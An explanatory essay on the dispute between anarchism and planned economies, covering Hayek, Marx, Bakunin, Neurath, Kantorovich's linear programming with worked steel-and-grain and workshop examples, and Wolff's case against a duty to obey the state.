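# Anarchism versus planned social organisation: can societies be planned toward collective goals, and should they be?

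## What the dispute is about

Anarchists and advocates of social planning disagree about how large numbers of people should arrange their work, goods and shared activities. Planners hold that a society can choose common goals and direct its resources toward them. Anarchists hold that nobody may rule others for the sake of such goals, and that people can cooperate by agreement instead. Market liberals also oppose planning, arguing that no planner can know enough to do it well and that millions of people do not share one set of goals. The dispute goes back to the workers' movements of the nineteenth century. It returned to the newspapers in 2026, when a columnist suggested that artificial intelligence might make a planned economy workable.

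### The terms

A state claims the right to make and enforce rules for everyone in a territory. A chess club also has rules, but it can do little more than expel a member who breaks them, and it has no claim on people who never joined. A town uses state power when it fines a visitor for bad parking, and the visitor must pay despite never having agreed to the town's rules. People may obey a state whether or not it has a right to their obedience. In its discussion of political authority, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "de facto authority" for a state that keeps public order and issues rules that its subjects generally obey, because many of them think it has the right to rule. Anarchists agree that states have this kind of authority but deny that they have a right to rule.

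Anarchism is the view that rule by a state is unjustified and that social order should rest on free agreement, meaning cooperation that the parties arrange themselves with no authority above them. The phrase "free agreement" comes from the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. His *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article *Anarchism* (1910) described a society in which countless voluntary groups would handle production, trade, sanitation, education and even defence, and would join in federations from the local to the international. A federation is a union of self-governing groups that send delegates with limited, revocable instructions. A rough comparison is a football league whose clubs agree on fixtures and remain free to leave. Kropotkin's society is highly organised, so "anarchy" in this sense does not mean disorder. Not all anarchists call for revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's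 *Anarchism* (2017) describes philosophical anarchists who think no state has a right to command but see no strong duty to abolish existing states.

In a market, people buy and sell at prices they accept. If flour becomes more expensive, a baker bakes fewer loaves or charges more for them without being ordered to. Under central planning, one authority directs the whole economy's resources under a single plan, and an office decides how much flour the bakery receives and how many loaves it must deliver. In the Soviet Union, the state planning agency, Gosplan, set the targets, and a supply agency, Gossnab, allotted materials to the factories.

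A collective goal is an aim that someone attributes to a society as a whole, as distinct from the aims of its members. For example, a country may have the collective goal of halving its coal use, while a household there may want only a warm house at a low price. The distinction matters mainly when someone speaks for the whole society and some members want something else.

### Everyone plans

The word "planning" causes a confusion that the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, the best-known critic of central planning, tried to clear up in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He pointed out that anyone who is "not a complete fatalist" plans. A family that saves for a house plans, and so does a city that lays out streets. Economists study how people arrange their affairs, so they can hardly object to planning in this sense.

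Hayek objected to a single plan for everything. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he called all economic activity planning and said the dispute was over who should do it. The choice was whether one authority should plan for the whole system or many people should make their own plans and coordinate them through competition. He also described a compromise, planning by organised industries, which he said many people talk about but few like when they see it, since it amounts to monopoly.

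Given this distinction, some common examples of planning don't show whether one plan could run a whole economy. Defenders of planning often point out that large companies plan production across dozens of divisions. But a company can use market prices for steel and labour, while a single plan for the whole economy has no outside market to take prices from. Similarly, a government that subsidises solar panels, or publishes forecasts so that firms can adjust in time, steers a market economy without replacing it.

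"Who plans?" is a good question, but Hayek's way of putting it also leaves out part of the dispute. In 1944 he asked whether "the holder of coercive power" should confine itself to general conditions or direct all activity from the centre. Both alternatives include a state, and an anarchist wants to know why there should be such a holder at all. The choice between one authority and many separate people also leaves out those who want to plan together, by vote or by negotiation.

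### Four questions

People who argue about planning tend to run four questions together:

1. Does a society have goals that anyone can state clearly enough to plan by?
2. Can anyone know enough to pursue those goals well?
3. May anyone impose them on people who disagree?
4. Does cooperation among very large numbers of people need command?

Nearly everyone in a city hit by an epidemic wants it to end, but they may disagree about how many businesses should close to end it a week earlier. The health office may not know which households lack food or which nurses could work an extra shift. It also has to decide whether it may lock in residents who refuse to stay at home. Neighbours may organise deliveries without being told to, or they may fail to.

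A person can answer these questions in almost any combination. Someone might believe that the health office knows everything it needs but has no right to lock a door, or accept that right but doubt that the office knows which doors to lock. Settling one question can therefore leave the others open. A perfect computer, for instance, would help with knowledge but would not show that people who dislike the plan must obey it.

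The questions overlap in places. Hayek wrote in 1945 that the economic problem is to use resources well for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". On that view, people's goals are part of the scattered knowledge a planner lacks, so doubts about the second question also raise doubts about the first. The third and fourth are also linked, because a plan whose goals many people reject will need more command to carry out.

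### Four positions, and where they cross

Central planners hold that a public authority can draw up one plan for the economy and make it binding. Most have been socialists, who think private owners seeking profit will not direct steel, labour and research to the needs that matter most.

Anarchists want groups of producers and consumers to arrange work and common services by free agreement. They object to a planning authority, as they do to any government, because it rules people.

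Market liberals want a limited state that enforces general rules and leaves owners to decide how to use resources, guided by prices. They think the relevant facts are spread among millions of people, and that prices let those people adjust to one another without anyone collecting the facts.

Democratic planners want planning without rule from above. They think the people affected by a decision should set and revise the goals, through assemblies, councils or negotiation between workplaces and consumers.

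| | Can anyone state society's goals? | Can anyone know enough? | May anyone impose the goals? | Does large-scale cooperation need command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planners | Yes, a public authority can rank them | Yes, with good statistics and calculation | Yes, on behalf of the whole society | Yes, a plan must bind those who carry it out |
| Anarchists | Groups can state their own; nobody can speak for all | No central body can; groups know their own needs | No | No, free agreement and federation are enough |
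| Market liberals | Only a few; most goals belong to individuals | No central body can; prices link what people know | General rules, yes; a single plan, no | Not for most production, though the state must enforce the law |
| Democratic planners | Yes, once the people affected have settled them | Yes, if those people take part | Only after a decision in which they had a say | Some binding decisions, open to revision |

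Real people fit the rows less neatly. Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the French writer who in 1840 first used "anarchy" as the name for a society without government, wanted to keep exchange. In Kropotkin's summary, Proudhon's producers would trade at cost, pay one another with cheques that stood for hours of labour, and borrow from a common bank at about one per cent or less. The American Josiah Warren had already opened a shop in Cincinnati in 1827 that traded goods hour for hour. The economist Murray Rothbard went much further and defended a capitalist anarchism, with private property and no state. Kropotkin would not have recognised him as a fellow anarchist, because he counted anarchists as the left wing of socialism and thought the state was the main support of capitalism.

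Other anarchists want planning from below, in which federated workplaces pool what they need and agree on what each will make. They closely resemble democratic planners, but the two differ over whether people who lose a vote must accept the result. The anarchists and their allies who met at Saint-Imier, Switzerland, in September 1872 denied in the *Resolutions of the Saint-Imier Congress* (1872) that the majority of any congress could impose its decisions on the minority. Democratic planners who need the plan to hold usually want the losing side to go along with it.

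Hayek distrusted planners but was not an anarchist. He wrote that the state would not "just do nothing" in any defensible system. He accepted bans on poisonous substances, limits on working hours and an extensive system of social services, provided that they did not become an indirect way of controlling prices or cripple competition across wide areas of the economy. He also thought the authorities must regulate directly where prices fail, as when nobody can charge each passer-by for a signpost, or when a factory owner does not pay for the damage the factory's smoke does to the neighbours.

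Hayek shared one conclusion with Kropotkin, who had written in 1910 that handing the land, mines, railways and banks to the state would create "a new instrument of tyranny". But Hayek wanted private owners under well-made law, whereas Kropotkin rejected both private ownership and law.

### From 1872 to 2026

The dispute first split a movement whose members all wanted to end capitalism. The International Working Men's Association, now usually called the First International, had brought together trade unions and socialist groups from several countries since 1864. Karl Marx was the leading figure on its General Council in London. His chief opponent was the Russian revolutionary Mikhail Bakunin, who wanted to abolish the state outright and drew his support mainly from the Spanish, Italian, Belgian and Swiss Jura federations.

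The two sides met at The Hague in September 1872. According to the resolutions in the International Working Men's Association's *1872 – The Hague Congress*, the delegates voted by 29 to 5, with 8 abstentions, that workers must form a political party and that "the conquest of political power" had become their great duty. They also strengthened the General Council, giving it the right to suspend whole federations. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *The International Workingmen's Association, 1872*, the opposition wanted to reduce the Council to a statistical office or a letterbox, and one of the Council's defenders replied that the International needed a head with plenty of brains.

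The letterbox proposal separates two functions that planners usually combine. Bakunin's allies accepted a centre that gathers information and passes it on, but objected to one that gives orders.

The congress then expelled Bakunin by 27 votes to 6, and his Swiss ally James Guillaume by 25 to 9, over a secret society that Bakunin had founded inside the International. According to the official record, many French and German delegates had already left, so the votes are a poor measure of the membership's views. About a week later the losing side met at Saint-Imier, rejected every resolution of the Hague congress and declared that the first duty of the working class was "the destruction of all political power". They warned that even a provisional revolutionary government would be as dangerous as the existing ones, and that workers who seized power would become a ruling class themselves. They said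 little about what should replace the state, proposing a free federation of producers and leaving the details to the revolution. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who had voted for both expulsions, soon answered the anti-authoritarians in an essay, arguing that modern industry cannot run without authority.

In 1917 the Bolsheviks, a Marxist party, took power in Russia and kept it, which the delegates at Saint-Imier had warned against. Soviet central planning took its lasting form in the 1930s, when the state set output targets and allotted materials for the whole country.

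By then economists had begun a separate argument about whether such a system could work. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises raised what is now called the calculation problem. He claimed that without private ownership there would be no market prices for machines and materials, so nobody could compare the costs of different ways of producing. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices, raising them where it saw shortages and lowering them where it saw surpluses. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) treats this scheme as an early algorithm, with observations, a rule for updating prices and firms that respond to them. Hayek's 1945 paper shifted the argument from calculation to gathering information, arguing that much of what the board would need to know exists only in the heads of people on the spot.

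The collapse of the Soviet Union and its planning system in 1991 is some evidence that Mises and Hayek were right, but not the proof that many people took it to be. Soviet planners worked without market prices and under one-party rule, and the collapse alone does not show which did more damage.

Interest revived with computing. In the early 1970s Chile tried to manage factories using a computer and a control room in Santiago, until a military coup ended the experiment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued that modern machines could do the arithmetic for a plan in physical units. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu wrote that if AI fulfilled even part of its promise, it might serve the planned economy, which had never been realistic "until now". The International Network for Democratic Economic Planning (INDEP)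 reprinted the passage in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026).

Replies came quickly. The blogger Streetwise Professor, in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, called Sandbu an idiot and said that Hayek had largely settled the matter in 1945. The Dutch pension investor APG answered more patiently in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026). It grants that AI might solve today's information problem but argues that much of the relevant information does not exist until somebody tries something new. It also asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures deserve a second chance. That question is about authority as much as knowledge, and market liberals face a version of it too. APG worries that a single AI company, dominant in production and close to the government, could bring back something like central planning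 through the free market.

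## The case for central planning

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote little about how a planned economy would work from day to day. They mainly argued that an unplanned economy wastes goods and lives, and that people could control the economy if they owned its factories and land in common. Later, the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath asked how a society could choose a plan without using money as its measure. The economist Wassily Leontief and the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed ways to compute a plan.

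### Slumps and idle hands

In a nineteenth-century factory, hundreds of people worked to one plan, but the owner produced for a market without knowing how much rivals would supply or buyers would want. Engels, in *Socialism*, a pamphlet whose main text dates from 1877, called this the "anarchy" of production. He meant the lack of a plan, not the anarchism of his opponents.

Engels blamed slumps on the lack of a plan. He wrote that trade had broken down about once every ten years since 1825, and that the sixth breakdown was under way. Goods piled up unsold, factories closed, and workers went without necessities "because they have produced too much of the means of subsistence". The machines still worked and people wanted jobs, but owners run machines only when they expect a profit. Even in good years, competition forced owners to install better machines, which left some workers without jobs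 while others worked too long. The fear of losing their jobs too kept down the wages of those still employed.

Engels wanted society to take over the means of production and run them "according to the needs of the community and of each individual". Planners could then set idle people to work on idle machines whether or not anyone profited. He thought capitalists had already shown that planning was practical. In 1890, 48 English alkali works merged into one company with a capital of £6 million, which ran them on a single plan. But planning every industry is a large step beyond planning one, since the alkali company could still use outside prices.

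Besides waste, Marx and Engels objected to people's lack of control over the economy. People's own actions cause prices and slumps, yet each person experiences them as outside forces. When a town loses its steelworks because the world price of steel has fallen, nobody has decided that the town should decline, and nobody there could have voted against it. Engels compared social forces to electricity, which is destructive as lightning but useful in the telegraph once people understand it. He thought a common plan would let people control their own social organisation, so that their actions would more often have the results they intended.

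Engels did not think that state ownership was enough. A state that took over industries under capitalism would become a "national capitalist" and exploit more people than before. He expected the state to die out only after the workers had taken power and abolished classes, when "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". He gave the same answer to anarchists who wanted to abolish the state at once. This answer depends on an office being able to allocate steel and working hours without governing anyone, which anarchists doubt.

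Slumps have continued since 1877, but governments have learned to soften many of them with public spending and cheaper credit, without planning the whole economy. Slumps alone are therefore weaker evidence for central planning than Engels believed. He also expected planned production to grow almost without limit, so he had little reason to ask how a society should choose between two good uses of the same steel.

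### Neurath's plans in physical units

In a passage from *Capital* that appears in Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004), a translated collection, Marx describes "an association of free men" who own their means of production in common and treat all their labour as one fund. They divide their working time among different jobs according to their needs, as Robinson Crusoe does alone on his island. Neurath wanted to know how a whole society could divide its labour this way.

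Neurath (1882–1945) learned about planning by studying war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* (2024), he studied the economies of the Balkan wars and then headed a section on war economy in Austria's Ministry of War. Wartime governments directed production toward what they needed instead of leaving it to profit, and he proposed that they do the same in peacetime. In March 1919 a revolutionary government in Bavaria made him president of its central planning office. The revolution soon collapsed, and he avoided prison partly because he had insisted that his job was technical, not political.

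His main claim was that no single unit can measure everything that matters in an economy. In a 1925 essay he described a farmer who can spend his time growing more grain or draining a swamp that breeds malaria. If he grows grain, he will eat better but be ill more often than if he drains the swamp. He has no common unit for comparing the two lives, so he has to imagine both and decide which is better.

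The difficulty grows with two farmers. Suppose there are two possible measures, and so four possible results, one for each farmer under each measure. One measure gives farmer A the best of the four and farmer B the worst, while the other gives both something in between. Ranking all four already requires comparing one man's happiness with another's, and even a person who could do this could not say which measure gives the greater total. Neurath thought that one life can be better than another but never twice as good, so nobody can add up the value of different lives.

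Neurath argued that reducing everything to a sum of money leaves out much of what people care about. A factory's profit reflects its income, its spending and the change in its assets over the year, but not its workers' health or the needs of people not yet born. In his example, burning too much coal now may leave thousands to freeze later, while saving it will have wasted human effort if engineers learn to use water power or solar heat. A market liberal could answer that a mine owner who expects a shortage has a reason to leave some coal in the ground, but that reason is much weaker when the shortage is a century away.

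Neurath therefore separated the experts' work from the choice of plan. Statisticians would record the country's stocks and how people live, including their food, housing, working hours, illnesses and leisure. Experts in a central office would then draw up several complete plans. Each would list the stocks at the start of the year, how to combine land, materials and labour, what people would receive, and the stocks left at the end. A political body would choose one plan as a whole, and the office would carry it out, changing it during the year if necessary. Neurath compared this to a state budget, since a parliament can decide to build schools without working out what education is worth in money.

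He also gave a small example, in which two plans produce the same amount of bread:

| | Plan I | Plan II |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy work | 10 people, 4 hours each, 6 illnesses | 5 people, 3 hours each, 8 illnesses |
| Light work | 5 people, 6 hours each, 2 illnesses | 10 people, 7 hours each, 3 illnesses |
| Total hours | 70 | 85 |
| Total burden in points | 85 | 75 |

Someone who counts only hours will prefer Plan I. Neurath then tried a points system in which heavy work and illness add to the burden, and Plan II came out ahead. He accepted points as a convenience, for instance in sharing out bread. But he wanted planners to check that the points led to the same choice people had made when they looked at each plan as a whole, and he considered the points wrong if they didn't.

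Mises claimed that planners cannot compare costs without market prices, and Neurath answered him with a passage from Mises's own writing. The Dutch East India Company once destroyed part of its coffee stocks to keep the price up, and Mises condemned this because it left people poorer. But the company profited from it, so Mises must have had in mind a kind of wealth that its accounts did not measure. Neurath asked why people should not judge every business by that standard. He saw little difference between throwing fish back into the sea and keeping fishing boats in port because hungry people can't pay enough.

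This argument is stronger about ends than about means. It shows that profit is not the final test of an economy, which Mises could accept, but not how an office could compare a thousand ways of building a fishing boat without prices. Neurath argued that people already make such decisions without prices. The captain of a battleship, for example, weighs the range of the guns, the power of the engines and the stores of food and ammunition. The example is fair, but the captain's only aim is to win the battle, while the members of a society have many aims.

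Neurath usually imagined a parliament or other representatives making the choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his models as democratic in intention. Yet his 1925 essay allowed for "a body with dictatorial powers", and the method itself works equally well in either case. He also did not want workers to run their own factories. He feared that each factory would then act independently, so elected factory councils would mainly check on the managers, who would answer to higher councils.

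### Computing a consistent plan

Before anyone can choose between plans, they need to check that each plan produces enough of every good for both consumption and production. Suppose an economy makes only steel and grain. Making 1 unit of steel uses 0.2 units of steel for tools and 0.1 units of grain to feed the horses that haul the ore. Making 1 unit of grain uses 0.3 units of steel for ploughs and 0.4 units of grain for seed. If people want 45 units of each for their own use, the economy must produce more than 45 of each, because production uses up some of both.

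A planner can find the total by working backwards. Making 45 steel and 45 grain uses 22.5 steel (0.2 × 45 + 0.3 × 45) and 22.5 grain (0.1 × 45 + 0.4 × 45). Making those uses another 11.25 of each. The amounts, starting from 45, keep halving and add up to 90. So the economy must produce 90 steel and 90 grain, and half of each goes back into production.

A planner who stopped after the first step would order only 67.5 of each, and people would get 33.75 instead of 45. According to *Optimizing things in the USSR*, by the data scientist Chris Said (2016), Soviet officials who worked by hand often stopped at about that point, and factories ran short of supplies.

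Leontief's input-output method does the whole sum at once. Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, his Nobel lecture, traced the method to balance tables that Soviet statisticians had drawn up in the 1920s and that Leontief later developed with American data. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, sets it out in three symbols. A is the table of recipes, with a column for each product that lists what one unit of it uses up. The list x gives the total output of every good, and the list d gives what should be left for people to use. Total output has to cover both uses:

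x = Ax + d

The goods used up in production are Ax. Moving them to the other side gives (I − A)x = d, where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. Solving for total output gives the general formula:

x = (I − A)⁻¹d

The same formula works for two goods or two million, although the computation becomes much harder. For steel and grain, leaving 1 unit of steel for use requires producing about 1.33 units of steel and 0.22 units of grain in total. Leaving 1 unit of grain requires producing about 0.67 units of steel and 1.78 units of grain.

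Suppose some people would rather have more steel, say 54 units, and accept 36 units of grain. The formula gives a total output of 96 units of steel and 76 of grain. Suppose also that a unit of steel takes 7 hours of labour and a unit of grain takes 3.

| | Even plan | Steel-heavy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Left for use | 45 steel, 45 grain | 54 steel, 36 grain |
| Total output | 90 steel, 90 grain | 96 steel, 76 grain |
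| Hours in the mills | 630 | 672 |
| Hours on the farms | 270 | 228 |
| Total hours | 900 | 900 |

Both plans are internally consistent, and both take 900 hours, because a unit of either good takes 10 hours of labour, including the labour that went into its inputs. People can therefore give up 9 units of grain for 9 of steel without working any longer. Counting labour gives no reason to prefer either plan, which would not have surprised Neurath. Someone has to decide whether nine more units of steel are worth nine fewer of grain, and whether it matters that 42 hours of work move from the fields to the mills.

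The example supports part of the planners' case because it shows, without using prices, which combinations of goods an economy can produce and how much labour they take.

### Kantorovich and the best use of machines

Leontief's method assumes one recipe for each product. Real producers can usually make a product in several ways, so a planner also has to choose among recipes. Kantorovich met this problem when the Soviet Plywood Trust asked mathematicians in Leningrad how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines. The solution raised output by 5 per cent over the obvious arrangement, with no new equipment.

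Kantorovich (1939), in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, showed that many planning problems, such as cutting boards with the least scrap or dividing farmland among crops, share a mathematical form. Economists now call the technique for solving them linear programming. The planner looks for the quantities that make some total as large as possible within a set of limits. "Linear" means that everything grows in proportion, so twice the output takes twice the inputs.

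His simplest example is a workshop that makes an item out of two parts, A and B. In a day, a milling machine can make 10 of A or 20 of B, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and an automatic lathe 30 or 80. The shop has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. If every machine splits its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the shop makes 77 complete items.

The shop can do better if each machine does what it is relatively good at. Making one A on a turret lathe means forgoing one and a half B, compared with more than two and a half on the automatic lathe. So the turret lathes should make only A, the automatic lathe only B, and the milling machines some of both to equalise the numbers of A and B. The shop then produces 86 items, about 11 per cent more. An engineer can work this out for seven machines without an algorithm, but few could do it by common sense for seventy.

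Kantorovich solved the larger cases by giving each part a score, which he called a resolving multiplier. In this workshop, A gets 2 and B gets 1. A turret lathe scores 40 making A or 30 making B, so it should make A. The automatic lathe scores 60 making A or 80 making B, so it should make B. The milling machines score 20 either way, so they can make whichever part is needed. With the right scores, each operator can choose the right job without seeing the whole plan.

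The economist Tjalling Koopmans later called such numbers shadow prices. A shadow price is how much more the planner could achieve with a little more of something scarce. In Kantorovich's workshop, an extra tenth of a day on the automatic lathe would allow about 2.7 more items, counting fractions of an item, against about 0.7 for a milling machine, so the manager knows which machine to repair first. Planners see this as an answer to Mises, because it lets them compare costs without a market in machines.

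Planners can use shadow prices for costs that ordinary prices leave out. Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay mostly sceptical of planning, points out that a planner can include a limit on pollution like any other limit in the plan. Its shadow price then shows how much production people give up for cleaner air. Said describes a group of Soviet economists in the 1960s, known as the "optimal planners", who thought computers could find better prices than traders guessing by trial and error. They also wanted to write full employment into the plan as a limit, and to rank goods by their value to society rather than by what the rich would pay.

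### Fixing the assortment

Linear programming needs something to maximise, and with more than one product the obvious choice is a weighted sum of the outputs. In the steel-and-grain economy with 900 hours available, if planners count each unit of steel as 2 and each unit of grain as 1, the steel-heavy plan scores 144 and the even plan 135. If they reverse the weights, the steel-heavy plan scores 126 and the even plan still scores 135.

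Neither plan gets the highest such score, though. Every unit takes 10 hours, so a planner who values steel even slightly more than grain gets the highest total by making 90 steel for use and leaving no grain. But people want more steel when they have little of it, and they always want something to eat.

Kantorovich avoided the need for weights by fixing the proportions of goods in advance and then finding the largest output in those proportions. The Plywood Trust had told him that its output must contain the five kinds of wood in the proportions 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14 per cent. In the steel-and-grain economy, a state that orders equal amounts can produce at most 45 units of each. If it orders three units of steel for every two of grain, it can produce at most 54 of steel and 36 of grain.

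Kantorovich thought this especially suited a socialist economy. A capitalist owner would switch to whatever sold best, he wrote, but a Soviet enterprise had to fulfil the state's plan for every kind of product. Each kind mattered because a surplus of one part could not make up for a shortage of another.

### What the method takes as given

Planners who fix the assortment of goods still have to choose goals. As Shalizi notes, they must set either the relative values of goods or the proportions, and somebody has to defend the proportions. Shadow prices can't settle the choice, since the planner derives them from the goal. If the item in Kantorovich's workshop needed three of part B for each A, the right scores would be 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, even with the same machines.

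Kantorovich admitted in 1975 that it was difficult to define the goal for a whole economy, because models described consumers' wishes less well than they described industry. He suggested a compromise between several aims, or letting experts decide on consumption, but conceded that "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution".

The planner also needs thousands or millions of correct technical figures like the 0.2 and 0.3 in the steel-and-grain example. Kantorovich said that many of these figures contained large errors or did not exist, because nobody had needed them before. The plan must also use specific categories, because if it lists only "steel tubes", factories may receive the right tonnage of the wrong tubes. The inputs needed per unit also change with scale, since a plant may need less labour per unit when it runs at full capacity. Samothrakis proposes asking each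 producer for a curve instead of a single number, showing, for example, how much milk it needs to make one pound of cheese, two pounds, and so on.

Finally, the people who supply the figures have to tell the truth. Suppose the steel mill's manager claims that making a unit of steel takes 0.3 units of steel, when it really takes 0.2. To leave 45 units of each good for use, the planners will now order about 104 units of steel and 92 of grain, and about 1,004 hours of work instead of 900. The mill ends up with about 10 spare units of steel, and the planners can't detect the error from the formula. A manager who expects trouble for missing a target has a good reason to do this every year. Kantorovich said that planning would depend on giving people a personal interest in correct information, and that building such a system was "not an easy job". Shalizi thinks the problem has no good mathematical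 solution.

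## The anarchist case against rule from above

A planning office might overcome every difficulty that Kantorovich admitted, with correct technical figures, honest managers and a plan chosen by an elected parliament. Some people would still run the office, and everyone else would still have to do what the plan required. Anarchists have three arguments against this, and each could hold even if the other two failed. They expect people who rule in the workers' name to end up ruling in their own interest. They deny that anyone has a right to be obeyed. They also think people can run large undertakings by agreement, and so don't need rulers.

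### Former workers and state engineers

In 1873, a year after the Hague congress expelled him, Bakunin attacked Marx's politics in *Statism and Anarchy*. Marx and Engels had written in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that the workers should organise themselves as the ruling class. Bakunin asked whom they would rule, and guessed the peasants, or the Slavs if Germans made the revolution. He also asked whether all 40 million Germans would be members of the government. If everyone governed, he argued, there would be nobody to rule and so no state.

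Bakunin argued that since the people could not all govern, a "people's state" would mean rule by a few elected people. He thought elections made such rule more dangerous, because the rulers could pass off their own decisions as the people's will. Even rulers who had been workers, he thought, would soon look down on other workers "from the heights of the state". Marx's followers also claimed to have a science of society, and Bakunin expected them to treat everyone who had not learned it as unfit to take part in government.

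He then described the economy he expected, in which the leaders would set up a single state bank and take control of all commerce, industry, farming and even science. They would divide the people into an industrial army and an agrarian army under "state engineers", who would form "a new privileged scientific and political class". Bakunin took most of this from the *Manifesto*'s list of measures, but his translator notes that he added the state engineers himself. They matter most to his argument because an engineer who decides where people work and what supplies they get has power over them, even without owning the factory.

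Marx's followers replied that this dictatorship would be brief and would prepare the people for freedom. Bakunin answered that "no dictatorship can have any other objective than to perpetuate itself". He also saw a contradiction in their position, because they said the state had to be abolished for the people to be free, but the people would have no reason to abolish a state that really belonged to them.

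The book also contains crude abuse of Germans and Jews, and Bakunin's fears for the Slavs come partly from his dislike of Germans. His argument about people in office does not depend on any of this.

### Marx's replies

In 1874 Marx copied long extracts from Bakunin's *Statism and Anarchy* into a notebook and wrote comments between them. A Soviet journal first printed these notes, the *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* (1926), so Bakunin, who died in 1876, never saw them. Marx is often rude ("Schoolboy stupidity!"), but he answers Bakunin almost line by line.

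Marx wrote that the workers would rule the capitalists for as long as capitalists existed and fought back. He thought a workers' government should improve the peasants' lives at once and let them come to collective ownership of their own accord, rather than simply abolish their property. This is a fair answer to the anarchists about Marx's own intentions, but those intentions could not bind later rulers, and Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms from 1929.

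Marx answered the question about the 40 million Germans with "Certainly! Since the whole thing begins with the self-government of the commune." He pointed out that a trade union does not put all its members on its executive committee. This comparison answers Bakunin's claim that a society with officials must have slaves, because people can appoint officers without becoming their slaves, and anarchists themselves appoint delegates. But it does not show how the members keep control of the committee. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels described how full-time officials had come to dominate the German Social Democratic Party, although its members elected their leaders. The officials had more experience and time than the members, and they controlled the party's newspapers.

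Marx's answer about former workers is weaker. He wrote that a worker in office remains a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council remains a capitalist. But the owner still lives off his factory's profits while he sits on the council, whereas a worker who becomes a minister leaves the workbench. If the ministry runs the factories, he is on the opposite side from his old colleagues in a dispute about wages.

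Marx also wrote that Bakunin would lose his fear of domination if he knew anything about the manager of a workers' cooperative factory. The example works for one factory, where the members can dismiss the manager and a member who dislikes the result can look for work elsewhere. But Bakunin was describing a single organisation that directs all production. A worker who quarrels with it has no other employer, and it also commands the police.

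Marx and Bakunin disagreed most deeply about what makes a ruling class. Marx thought that one class dominates another because of property. Once the workers had ended private ownership, sharing out public tasks would become "a business matter" that gave nobody power over anyone else. Bakunin thought that control was enough to make a ruling class, even without ownership. In 1936 Stalin announced that the Soviet Union had no exploiting classes left, and his political police then began their deadliest two years. This supports Bakunin, but Marx thought that a workers' revolution required developed capitalism and a large industrial working class, and he mocked Bakunin for expecting a revolution among Slavic farmers and herders. Marxists can therefore say that Russia was the wrong place to try. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were far more industrial and also became one-party states, although the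 Soviet Union backed both systems.

Marx had already given a better reply in *The Civil War in France* (1871). There he praised the Paris Commune, the revolutionary council that governed the city for two months that year, because voters could recall its members at short notice and its officials earned workmen's wages. Both rules make it harder for officials to become a separate class.

Bakunin also overstated his case. Britain's wartime government could order people into particular jobs, and its successors gave up that power within a few years of 1945. But Britain had kept rival parties and newspapers that could criticise the government, which suggests that those checks matter more than rulers' promises to step aside. Bakunin's warning also applies to revolutionaries who don't control a state. In 1870 he wrote to a friend that their secret allies should steer the revolution through a "collective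 dictatorship" without official titles, but people can't remove leaders they don't know about.

### The bootmaker and the ruler

Bakunin was willing to rely on experts. In *God and the State*, published after his death, he writes that he defers to the bootmaker about boots and to the architect or engineer about houses, canals or railways. He listens to them, compares several opinions and keeps his right to criticise. He follows their advice because his own reason tells him to, and he lets none of them impose it on him. Since nobody knows everything, he argues, each person leads in some matters and follows in others.

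Bakunin made a similar distinction between kinds of influence. K. J. Kenafick, in his foreword to Bakunin's *Marxism, Freedom, and the State* (1950), quotes a passage in which Bakunin accepts the "natural influences" that people have on one another. Bakunin wanted to abolish only influence that comes from legal privilege or official position. A respected midwife has natural influence on the mothers in her village. If the law made them obey her, she would have the kind of influence he opposed.

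Philosophers now make much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give people reasons to act. Bakunin accepted theoretical authority but rejected practical authority when it came with a right to command.

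Bootmakers are an easy case because a customer can go to another one and a bad boot hurts only its wearer. A city usually has one water supply, so households can't each decide whether their water is chlorinated. Anarchists can say that the engineers should advise an assembly and then carry out its decision. This keeps the engineers from ruling the assembly, but a household that voted against chlorine still has to drink chlorinated water.

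### Wolff and the duty to decide

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, argued that such a household has no duty to obey, however fair the vote. Bakunin's argument was a prediction about how rulers behave, so better rulers could prove it wrong. Wolff's argument would apply to perfect rulers too. It has five steps:

1. A state claims supreme authority in its territory, and authority is the right to command and to be obeyed.
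2. To obey is to do what someone says *because* that person says so.
3. Anyone who can choose and reason has a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which includes working out for themselves what they ought to do. Wolff calls this autonomy.
4. People who obey let someone else make that decision, so they neglect the duty.
5. Nobody can therefore have a duty to obey a state simply because it is the state.

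Wolff thought an anarchist should treat their own government as a tourist treats a foreign one, keeping its laws out of prudence or because a particular law does some good. He gave the example of a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders because confusion would lead to deaths. The passenger doesn't accept that the captain has a right to be obeyed, and would act the same way if another passenger had started giving the orders and everyone was following them.

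The Mises Institute quotes Wolff's argument that a state does not solve the problem by limiting its own claims. If it excuses conscientious objectors from war, for example, it still decides what counts as a conscientious objection.

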